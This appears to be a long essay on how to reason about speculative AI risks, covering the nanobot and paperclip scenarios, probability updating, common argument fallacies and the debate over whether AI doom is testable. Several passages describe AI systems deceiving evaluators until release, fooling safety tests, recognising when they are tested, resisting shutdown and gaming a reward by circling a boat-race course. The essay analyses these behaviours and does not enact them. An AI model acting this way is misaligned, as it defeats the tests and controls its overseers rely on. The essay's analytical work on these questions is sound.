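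The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2023), a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, looked into this in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's own, and a search of academic papers found no use of it. But researchers have studied a related idea, building diamond-like structures by pushing molecules into place mechanically instead of letting them bump into one another in a liquid or gas.

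In the early 2000s, a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to develop this in four steps: make a working prototype, assemble complex structures under programmed control, do many assemblies at once, and build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. They are nowhere near these goals, and as far as titotal can tell, all their publications are theoretical or computational.

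That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build such machines soon. It's weaker evidence that nobody can build them, since the group had much less money than it wanted and ambitious projects usually run late.

*grey goo is unlikely* objects on chemical grounds that controlling atoms so precisely would take something closely resembling an enzyme. Living cells already run on enzymes, so a nanobot designed to meet this objection might look like a microbe. One reader commented under titotal's post that highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone even if they contained no diamond. That may be true, but it is a different scenario and needs evidence from biology.

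The weakness of the nanobot story is not enough to dismiss AI risk as a whole. In Grace's outline, nanobots are one means of destroying humanity quickly, which is one of two routes under one premise. Even a complete refutation of the nanobot story would not affect the gradual route or any other quick method. According to titotal, the critic Émile Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. titotal did not go that far, and told readers that the post investigated one proposed method and did not claim to debunk AI risk as a whole.

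Readers of titotal's post used a ship much like the one above to argue about whether the failure of one scenario should lower anyone's confidence in the general case at all. One reader imagined a woman called Alice who keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. Alice may still be right that it will sink, but her listeners should become somewhat less confident that it will.

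Another reader answered that this misdescribes the theory. The prediction was that a saboteur would sink the ship, and exploding boilers were only one answer to people who asked how. A saboteur, unlike a storm, can switch to another method if the boilers turn out to be sound. Ruling out one method therefore removes only the cases in which the harm depends on that method. If a saboteur could have used another method in 90 of the 120 boiler cases, only 30 cases depend on the boilers. Ruling those out leaves 270 sinkings in 970 cases, so the probability falls only from 0.30 to about 0.28.

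But the probability does fall, and one comment on Alice's side explains why it should. If people who fear the saboteur offer their ten clearest ways to sink the ship, and all ten turn out to be impossible, everyone should worry less. If ten failures together lower the probability, at least one of them must have lowered it.

Yudkowsky offers nanobots as a "lower bound", meaning that a superhuman AI could do at least this well and would probably find something better. The example is supposed to show that at least one quick method exists. If nanobots are impossible, the AI might have other methods, but people have lost their best example of one.

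The remaining dispute is over whether the difficulties human researchers face would also limit a superhuman AI. One critic complained that titotal mostly assesses how soon human researchers could build such machines, which does not settle what a far more capable AI could do. Another reader asked what could count as evidence against a method, if not the physical difficulties. Both have a point. Slow progress by a small, poorly funded team is weak evidence of what an AI that could do the work of thousands of scientists could achieve, but a chemical obstacle that no design can get round would stop the AI too.

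### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in 2003. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such a literal system would fail its early tests.

Some AI systems do pursue goals in this literal way. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI trained to play a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They think systems designed like this would be more useless than dangerous in the real world. The example partly supports both sides, because it shows that an AI can score well on the goal it was given while missing what its designers wanted, but also that the designers could hardly miss the failure.

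The paperclip story has two readings, and the objection works against only one of them. In the first, the AI doesn't understand what its owners meant, so it would probably do badly in tests. In the second, it understands what they meant but has a different goal. If it also understands that its owners will shut it down for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can.

The second reading leads back to deceptive alignment, which is on Grace's list. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its makers wanted, so that they will release it. The makers would see good test results in that case too.

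Narayanan and Kapoor answer this too, without relying on the system being stupid. They point out that defenders can examine its internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put several layers of protection between it and anything important. Those who fear superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would defeat all these efforts. The paperclip scenario has no bearing on this disagreement, which is about how good the detection will be compared with the deception.

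In Grace's outline, the paperclip maximiser is mostly an illustration of the premise that an AI's goals would probably be very bad for people. She gives several reasons for that premise, including that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI system a specific goal. The test objection does not refute this reason.

An objection to the premise itself would weaken the general case more, and Grace offers one. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving just one thing, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could lead to a terrible future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would also ruin a picture of a face, but AI systems that learn from many pictures of faces hardly ever leave it out. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, many scenarios become less likely at once, including the paperclip one. Grace acknowledges that this would not remove the risk from a system that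 only pretends to have those values.

### Rogue AI is not the only route

All the AI scenarios so far involve a system that acts against its makers. Many people find this implausible because they are used to technology that humans ultimately control. Some of them then dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. This is a mistake, because rejecting one kind of scenario doesn't rule out other ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

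An AI that did exactly as it was told could also contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose AI made scientific work much faster and cheaper, and a small group who wanted to kill as many people as possible asked it to design a virus. If it helped them, the result could be terrible even though no one had lost control of the AI. Some people who worry about AI therefore argue that the basic danger is the power it gives to whoever or whatever uses it, and that loss of control is only one way that power could do harm.

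This general case is broader than Grace's. All her premises concern the goals and abilities of AI systems themselves, so refuting them would not count against the virus scenario. Someone who rejects the rogue AI scenario needs separate reasons to reject the virus scenario, and may have good ones.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk from biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for AI. But they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online. They expect existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, to work against attackers who use AI too. Their argument is more convincing for an AI that repeats what is already online than for one that could invent a new weapon or a way round the restrictions.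 Still, it is the right sort of argument because it deals with misuse directly.

The route also affects what we should do. Research on making AI systems obey their owners may prevent a rogue AI, but it does nothing to stop an owner from using an obedient one for murder. It might even make matters worse if it helps companies build and sell more powerful systems sooner.

### When people replace each scenario that fails

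People who believe in a danger can make the opposite mistake. They replace each refuted scenario with a new one and never become less confident.

Suppose a passenger accepted the figures in the table, including the 30% chance of sinking. Experts then rule out the boilers, the sandbar and the storm, but the passenger says the hull might leak and still puts the chance at 30%. There are 700 safe cases left, so a 30% chance requires 300 cases in which the ship sinks. The passenger had allowed only 30 for all other causes. To stay at 30%, he must now think leaks and collisions are ten times as likely as he did before.

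He may have a good reason, such as a report of rust below the waterline. But if he has learned only that three of his warnings were wrong, he has no reason. The leak has to come out of the 30 cases that were left.

More generally, if a scenario's failure would not lower people's confidence in a risk, its success should not raise it. Their confidence now should equal the average of what it would be after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. Suppose an inspection is equally likely to make the boiler scenario look better or worse. If a bad result for the scenario would lower the chance of sinking from 0.30 to 0.20, a good result must raise it to 0.40. If a bad result would leave it at 0.30, a good result must leave it there too. So people who say that a scenario's failure makes no difference to them cannot also use the scenario to persuade others. They can still use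 it purely as an illustration, but then they need to give the actual argument.

The best way to tell a legitimate revision from an evasion is to see whether people said beforehand which routes could lead to the outcome and what share of the risk they assigned to each. If they did, anyone can check whether their confidence has fallen by about the right amount. A new scenario is legitimate if it was on the list or fits within the share they set aside for routes nobody had thought of. Otherwise it needs new evidence strong enough to persuade someone who had never heard of the scenario it replaces.

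Hardly anyone states in advance how much of the total risk each scenario accounts for, so a reader usually has to rely on a weaker test. The reader can check whether people named the other routes before critics attacked the first one, and whether they called the scenario an illustration when they presented it or only afterwards.

Drexler does fairly well on this test. He moved his concern from accidents to deliberate use, but his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* already had a chapter on how states might use the technology as a weapon or to gain power. In 2004 he also said he had sketched grey goo as a worst case so that people would consider the risks alongside the benefits. By then he was trying to dissociate his field from grey goo, so this account is weaker evidence than the book.

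Yudkowsky also does reasonably well. A reader of titotal's post found a version of the nanobot story from about ten years earlier, in which Yudkowsky introduced it as "the concrete illustration I often use". But he didn't say how much of his argument depended on it, and someone who hears the same illustration for ten years may reasonably suppose that it is a large part of the argument.

Deceptive alignment also passes the test as a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Grace described it in 2022, three years before they published their objection to the paperclip maximiser, so nobody invented it to rescue that scenario. Whether any empirical test could count against deceptive alignment is a separate problem.

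If there is no earlier record, a reader can still ask, before the next refutation arrives, how much less worried someone would be if this scenario turned out to be impossible. Someone who answers "not at all" should be able to say what the worry does rest on. Grace does something similar for the holes she finds in the argument by describing what the world might look like if each of them mattered. In one such world, companies that tried to build AI systems without goals of their own would easily succeed. She wrote this down in advance so that people on either side could later compare it with what happened.

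The same rule applies to people who offer reassurance. Someone might sincerely argue that nobody can build a dangerous machine, that nobody would want to, and that its owners could always switch it off. But if he was 99% sure of safety when he had all three reasons, and is still 99% sure after two of them have failed, the last one must be enough to justify that confidence alone, and he should be willing to defend it on that basis.

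## How arguments about speculative risks go wrong

A badly constructed argument for a scenario can mislead people even when no one has refuted the scenario. Six faults in such arguments can each make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. Someone who finds one should try to repair the argument, because the danger may still be real.

### Detail makes a story convincing

Every detail in a story is one more thing that has to be true. An earthquake that causes a flood can't be more likely than a flood, because every time such an earthquake happens, there is also a flood. People who judge "A and B" to be more probable than B alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

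The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. The students were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right.

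The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so the researchers asked another group about a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. In that group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake on a version of the question.

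Doctors did no better in their own field. Over 100 of them ranked symptoms by how likely various patients were to have them. One patient had blood clots in the lung, which typically cause shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. In problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone.

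The forecasting questions are closest to arguments about speculative risks. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely an outcome was in 1983, and asked others about the same outcome with a cause added. Students answered the flood question. People at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, answered the other two.

| Outcome | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Average estimate |
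|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

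(The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high guesses.)

Each person saw only one version of a question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Reading about an invasion of Poland may have reminded some analysts of a cause the others had overlooked. A scenario can be useful in this way, but it should then raise the estimate for the outcome itself, which is always at least as probable as the scenario. Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make this mistake in ordinary life.

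People make fewer errors about combined conditions when they estimate numbers of people instead of percentages. In one study, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of students gave it a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked for numbers of men out of 100, and 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before answering the combined question.

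A reader can test a story about a risk by imagining 1,000 possible futures and counting those in which AI causes a catastrophe of any kind, then those in which it does so with a virus, then those in which it releases that virus at an airport. Each added detail can lower the count but never raise it. Details are still useful because they give other people something to check, but each one should make the person telling the story less confident that it will happen exactly that way.

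### An "if" that disappears

People sometimes begin an argument with a possibility and later treat it as a fact. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann named this the "if and then" syndrome. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) explains that a writer suggests a technology might be possible and then describes a consequence that needs attention now, which makes the technology seem certain to arrive.

One of Nordmann's examples is about immortality. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But nobody knows whether the treatment is possible, so it is unreasonable to say that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann does not quote anyone who says exactly this, but he gives real examples of a milder form of this mistake.

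One example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. According to the minutes, they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objects that nobody had given a reason to expect that it would.

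He was right about the reasoning, but the prediction was not absurd. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, over a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. A guess can turn out fairly well even if there were no good grounds for it.

Nordmann also criticises Nick Bostrom for writing that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, since nobody could be sure that they would not exist. Nordmann takes this to mean that such machines are as likely to exist by then as not. But Bostrom asks people only to consider the possibility, not to assume that the machines will exist.

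Nordmann also objects to speculation as a distraction, arguing that people should not waste their limited ethical concern on things that may never happen. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. She thinks people should focus on whatever does the most good, which can include preparing for an unlikely harm. She does not deny that the "if and then" syndrome can make a scenario look too probable, but thinks this is not enough to rule out speculation.

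People should be free to discuss unlikely harms, as Roache argues, but they should not lose track of how unlikely those harms are, as Nordmann argues. Grunwald, another writer on the ethics of nanotechnology, similarly accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on.

The remedy is to restate the conclusion with every "if" included. "Governments have two years to prepare" might become "if someone builds this machine, and if it works as its designers hope, governments will have two years to prepare". A reader can then ask what evidence there is for each condition. Nordmann thinks people did this properly with global warming, since they first asked whether the trend was real rather than how to live under water.

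Hannah Maslen, in an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, suggests a stricter rule, that the more people have to guess about a technology's features, the more they should stick to theory and avoid practical recommendations. This is sensible for detailed regulations but too strict for recommendations to investigate whether the conditions hold. Such an investigation may be cheap, and it makes most sense when people know little.

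### Stories in place of evidence

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words that fit a pattern. Students listed an average of 6.4 words that ended in "ing" but only 2.9 that had "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter.

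Films have many memorable robots that turn on their makers, but very few that do routine work for decades without incident. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "generalising from fictional evidence" for treating such stories as if they had happened, and complained about people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is scathing about AI speculation in general and about the prose of many science fiction writers. He accepts science fiction as a source of metaphors for thought experiments, but not as a source of valid forecasts.

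People also use stories to reassure. *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, makes fun of the fear that AI will destroy humanity. Cegłowski argues that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, so a very intelligent AI would probably not devote itself to making paperclips. He illustrates this with a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, which learns that its only purpose is to pass the butter and stares at its hands in despair. Like a film about killer robots, the scene is fiction and is not evidence about how real machines would behave.

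A simple way to test whether a story supports a claim about machines is to change the ending. Someone could easily write a scene in which the robot contentedly passes the butter for a hundred years. If that version is just as believable, the original scene doesn't support the claim. The claim then needs a real case, or an explanation of why machines would behave that way.

Made-up cases have a proper use in logic. An imaginary ship with sound boilers and a hole in its hull is enough to show that sound boilers do not guarantee a safe voyage, but it can't show how many real ships have holes.

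### An agent that can do anything

Suppose someone says that an AI which misbehaves in a test is dangerous, and that an AI which behaves well is only hiding its intentions. Both statements could be true. But if they assume the AI is clever enough to produce any result it likes, no test result can count against the claim that it is dangerous.

Some invented numbers show why it matters how well treacherous AI systems can fool safety tests. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 systems would betray their makers if released. Of the 800 harmless systems, 720 pass a safety test and 80 fail by accident. If the treacherous systems can fool any test, all 200 pass, and they make up about 22% of the 920 systems that pass. A system that passes is then slightly more likely to be treacherous than it was before the test, when the chance was 20%. If the test catches half of the treacherous systems, only 100 of the 820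 that pass are treacherous, or about 12%.

A good test result can be reassuring only if there is some limit to how well a treacherous system can deceive. Someone who won't name any limit has decided in advance that no test could reassure them.

People who imagine such agents often start from what the laws of nature allow. Nordmann points out that this is different from what anyone can build. An AI might eventually build things that people can't, but it would still need materials, time and a way to get instructions to a factory.

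It can be reasonable to expect an agent to succeed without knowing how it will do so. Most people would bet on a chess champion against a beginner, although they could not predict the champion's moves. But they know the champion's record and the rules both players must follow. They might change their bet if the champion started without a queen and most of the other pieces.

A better argument specifies what the agent could do. Cegłowski says that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would also depend on persuasion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replies in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an AI could hire someone to move the cat. An internet connection is enough to trade shares, send emails, make phone calls and hire freelancers. Banks and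 phone companies can check whether an AI could do these things through their systems and, if so, make them harder.

The same fault appears when people say that "someone" would notice the danger and switch the machine off. They seem to assume that this person is always awake, is never fooled and always controls the switch. In both cases it helps to write down what the agent cannot do, and then ask what result would be surprising if the theory were true.

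### Roko's basilisk

An argument can also go wrong by including one possibility and leaving out its opposite. A famous example appeared in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. A user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had not helped to bring it about. People called the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because the threat was supposed to apply only to those who had heard of it.

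In simplified form, the argument has five steps:

1. One day people may build a superintelligent AI that tries to do as much good as possible.
2. The sooner it exists, the more lives it can save, so it would want people in the past to have hurried.
3. It cannot reach into the past, but people might hurry if they expected it to punish those who knew about it and did not do all they could.
4. It would therefore carry out the punishment, perhaps by making simulated copies of those people and torturing the copies.
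5. So anyone who has read this far should do all they can to help build it.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't change how much they helped to create it and would only use up resources. Some theories of decision-making say that an agent can still have a reason to carry out a threat if people could accurately predict whether it would. But nobody in 2010 could accurately predict what an unbuilt AI would decide. The AI also gains nothing by making such threats if people refuse to give in to them. Step 4 also assumes that people should fear what happens to a copy as if it would happen to them.

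Even someone who accepts all this has no reason to accept step 5. Another AI might punish people who gave in to threats, or people who rushed to build a dangerous machine. Let *p* be the chance of an AI that punishes people who did not help, *q* the chance of an AI that punishes people who did, and *H* the harm that the punishment causes. The expected harm from refusing to help is *pH*, and the expected harm from helping is *qH*. The difference is

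(*p* − *q*) × *H*.

Roko's argument leaves out *q*. Imagining a worse punishment does not help, because it increases *H* for both threats. (Arguments that people should act because of a tiny chance of an enormous harm are often called Pascal's mugging.) *p* and *q* may not be equal, but someone who wants others to act has to give a reason to think *p* is larger, and Roko's story about one possible AI does not provide one.

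Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made the argument far better known. He later said he had not believed it, but had objected to someone publishing an idea they thought could hurt readers.

A reader can check for this fault by writing out the same argument for the opposite conclusion and asking what evidence favours the original. There is usually some. For example, someone who runs out of a burning building could be hit by a falling piano, but fires kill many more people than falling pianos do, so people should leave.

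### A strange conclusion from reasonable steps

Cegłowski's talk, which has the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People", is about arguments in which no single step looks wrong. He sets out six premises behind the fear of superintelligence:

- Thinking minds exist.
- Brains are made of ordinary matter.
- Minds much more intelligent than ours are possible.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
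- An artificial mind would work at the speed of a computer.
- It would want to improve itself.

He finds several of these easy to accept. Together they are supposed to show that an AI could quickly become powerful enough to destroy humanity.

In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), Cegłowski says that for someone who believes the conclusion, AI research matters more than malaria, war or starving children, because the whole future is at stake. An argument with such large consequences is worth rechecking step by step, because small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

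Cegłowski recommends judging arguments about speculative risks both on their merits, which he calls the inside view, and by who is making them and what they resemble, which he calls the outside view. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems impossible to refute. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and experience suggests that they belong to a cult.

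He thinks AI alarm fails on both views. He described AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quoted the line when the talk was circulating again. The complaint was fairer in 2016, because researchers can now at least test AI models for deception, although they can't test the whole argument.

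In its reply, MIRI accepts that it is reasonable to doubt an idea more if it looks cranky, but says that appearances should matter less once someone has heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Betting well would have required looking at the engineering.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different readers in mind. MIRI's advice suits people who can judge the engineering. Cegłowski was thinking of people who can't trust their own judgement of a clever argument, and he says he is one of them. He used to listen to late-night radio programmes about UFOs and drive home convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

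Someone who takes the outside view and rejects every strange claim because most are false may be right nearly every time. If one in 100 such claims is true, they will be right 99 times and miss the true one. That may be fine for claims about miracle diets, but it is a poor rule if one of the claims is about a danger to everyone, because they will reject the true warning for the same reason as the false ones.

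So a strange conclusion is a good reason to check the argument again, but not to reject it without checking. Cegłowski's own talk opens with an example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Although the idea sounded mad, they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and decided that there was a satisfactory margin of safety.

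A second look at the argument about superintelligence might start with its last premise, that every intelligent being wants to improve itself. Cegłowski doubts this, citing a brilliant roommate who did little except play *World of Warcraft*. MIRI replies that companies have a reason to build systems that solve more problems, and no similar reason to build the perfect lazy one. Neither point settles the question, but people can study how AI systems behave when they have a chance to gain more resources or abilities.

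### One argument, before and after

The following argument is invented, and contains all six faults.

> If a country lets an AI run its electricity grid, the AI may learn that blackouts give it power over people. Once the AI has that power, the government will have only weeks to act. One freezing night in January it will black out three cities, blame foreign hackers and wait for the generals to beg for help. Anyone who has seen a film about a rogue computer knows how this ends. Engineers say they would switch it off, but the AI will have thought of that. Such a disaster would be so terrible that even the smallest chance of it justifies banning AI from every machine that uses electricity.

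| Part of the argument | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| The January night, the three cities, the hackers and the generals | Each detail makes the story more vivid and less probable. |
| "If a country lets an AI…" becomes "Once it has that power…" | The writer has dropped the "if" without giving any evidence that it will happen. |
| "Anyone who has seen a film…" | A screenwriter chose that ending. |
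| "It will have thought of that" | The AI has no limits, so no safety measure could count against the story. |
| No mention of blackouts that AI might prevent | The writer has left out the opposite possibility, in which a ban causes harm. |
| A ban on AI in every machine that uses electricity | This would ban all AI, which should have sent the writer back to check the steps. |

There may be a real risk here. A version that other people could check might read as follows.

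Within ten years, some grid operators may let an AI system cut off power to whole districts without asking a person first. The system could then cause a large blackout by mistake, or because training had given it a goal that its owners did not intend. It could send commands only to equipment connected to it, and staff could still work the switches by hand, so the size of the risk depends on how much equipment it controls and how quickly staff could take over. Operators should test this on a simulated grid, including cases where the system would score better by disobeying. People should worry less if staff regain control within minutes every time, and more if the system ever finds a way to stop them. AI might also prevent blackouts by spotting faults early, so operators should compare the number of blackouts with and without it. Until they have these results, a person should approve any command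 that would cut off more than 10,000 homes.

The ten years and the 10,000 homes are guesses that the writer would have to defend. But an engineer who works on the grid could say whether they are reasonable, and whether staff can work the switches by hand.

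## Finding evidence about a risk that cannot be tested directly

When nobody can safely test for a harm directly, people can sometimes calculate whether it is possible. Otherwise, they can look for smaller or earlier events that should happen if the danger is real.

### Setting fire to the air

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could use a calculation to assess the risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If the bomb made the air around it hot enough for these reactions, and they heated the next layer of air enough to react too, the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere.

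In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued in a secret report against the idea that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Burning can spread only if the hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy as radiation. They compared the two rates at different temperatures and concluded that the losses are always greater than the gains, in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

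Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists studying whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted about as often as their size would allow, and that each reaction released the most energy they thought possible. The calculated energy losses still exceeded the gains, though at around 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times as large. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature.

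When nobody has measured a quantity, it is sensible to assume a value that exaggerates the danger, because the true value is then likely to be safer. This doesn't help if someone leaves out a reaction altogether, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did in 1954. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that the air might burn in some way they had not considered, and wrote that the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

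The further work was reassuring. Weapons designers found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose, with fuel chosen because it fuses easily. That would have been surprising if a bomb could start one in ordinary air by accident. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that setting off the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as seawater has.

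This worked because the question depended only on whether one quantity was larger than another, and physicists understood both. Nobody has a similar calculation for whether an advanced AI would turn against people.

### Smaller and earlier events

Without a calculation, people have to rely on precursor evidence, meaning observations of smaller or earlier events that a risk argument predicts before the main harm. To find some:

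1. State the argument for the risk, and the rival view that the risk is small.
2. Work out what each of them predicts about events that people can observe safely.
3. Write the predictions down before looking.
4. Look, and see which view made the result more probable.

Suppose a geologist warns that a hill may slide onto a village. If the hill is unstable, small cracks will probably open near the top after heavy rain, but stable hills sometimes crack too. Imagine 1,000 hills like this one (the numbers are invented).

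| | Cracks after heavy rain | No cracks after heavy rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unstable hills** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Stable hills** | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Cracks appear on 80% of the unstable hills and 20% of the stable ones, so they are four times as likely on an unstable hill as on a stable one. This factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio.

If the villagers find cracks, their hill is one of the 260 with cracks, 80 of which are unstable, so the chance that it is unstable rises from 10% to about 31%. If they find none, it is one of the 740 without cracks, 20 of which are unstable, so the chance falls to about 3%.

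Grass grows on both kinds of hill, so the likelihood ratio for grass is 1 and the villagers learn nothing from finding some. People who fear a risk and people who dismiss it both often collect observations that fit their view without asking whether they would expect the same observations if the other view were true.

The absence of cracks in a hillside is evidence of safety only if it has rained, because safe and unsafe hills look the same after a dry summer.

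A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is false. "The hill will slide one day" is not falsifiable in any useful sense, because the hill might still slide later, however long the villagers wait. Only the disaster itself would refute "The hill will never slide." Neither claim helps the villagers decide whether to move. The prediction about cracks does, because they can check it while they still have time to leave.

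### Is the case for AI doom testable?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superhuman AI trained with anything like present methods would have goals that nobody intended, and would kill everyone while pursuing them. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would love ice cream.

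*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering parables instead of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. They have a commercial reason to find the book unconvincing, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to defend it, but the argument still deserves an answer.

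They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence, and they accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligent AI "functionally unfalsifiable". They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee AI systems that could talk and reason well but were easy to make friendly, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with such systems all along.

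Barnett and colleagues offer a rival theory, that training an AI is more like bringing up a child than like evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine the system's behaviour. A person raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, and on this theory trainers should likewise mostly get what they train for.

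They end by comparing the book to theology. They say it describes ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, supports its claims with long chains of abstract reasoning, explains its ideas through allegories, and leads to a final judgement in which humanity is either saved or destroyed. They contrast this with belief in a flat Earth, which they would not call theological because people got that idea from looking at the ground.

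The comparison to theology is less useful than their demand for predictions. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also reasoned about an event that nobody had seen, but nobody would call their report theology, because readers could check each step against known physics. The book's weakness is that nobody can do this for its main step, which goes from how people train an AI to what a far more capable AI would want.

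### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has answered earlier complaints of this kind by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. Someone who drops an ice cube into hot tea can't predict its shape after ten seconds, but knows that it will melt. No one can predict exactly when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

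In both examples, though, people are confident because they have watched the same thing happen many times. Physicists know the atom's half-life only because they have measured other atoms of the same kind.

A good prediction about an endpoint usually implies some predictions about the path. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather on a particular day in 2100, but their models for that year also give temperatures for 2040. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next week. So it is fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for some predictions about the years before a catastrophe, but not for a date or a list of inventions.

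The stronger a claim about a risk is, the more evidence it needs. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, people could reasonably guess from watching birds that flying machines were possible. Human brains are likewise a reason to think that very intelligent machines are possible, and people don't need a record of successful forecasts to say so. But the claim that such machines would almost certainly kill everyone is stronger, more like predicting the year of the first flight and the number of passengers.

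### How much does good behaviour prove?

Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They argue that suspecting these systems of only pretending to be nice is like suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office. It is possible, but not plausible without specific evidence.

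The comparison depends on experience that nobody has with AI systems that could take over the world. People have eaten a great many cookies baked by colleagues and know that hardly any were poisoned.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that no known AI could survive without people or seize power, so a system that wanted to do either would gain nothing by trying. On this view, the conditions that would reveal the danger have not yet occurred. S.K. adds that the most advanced systems can probably tell when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative.

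Suppose an AI with safe goals behaves well in 98 of 100 situations, and one with dangerous goals behaves well in 90, because its makers have trained it to be polite. One good result is then only weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 98/90, or about 1.09. One bad result is stronger evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 10/2, or 5. It takes about 19 good results to offset one bad result.

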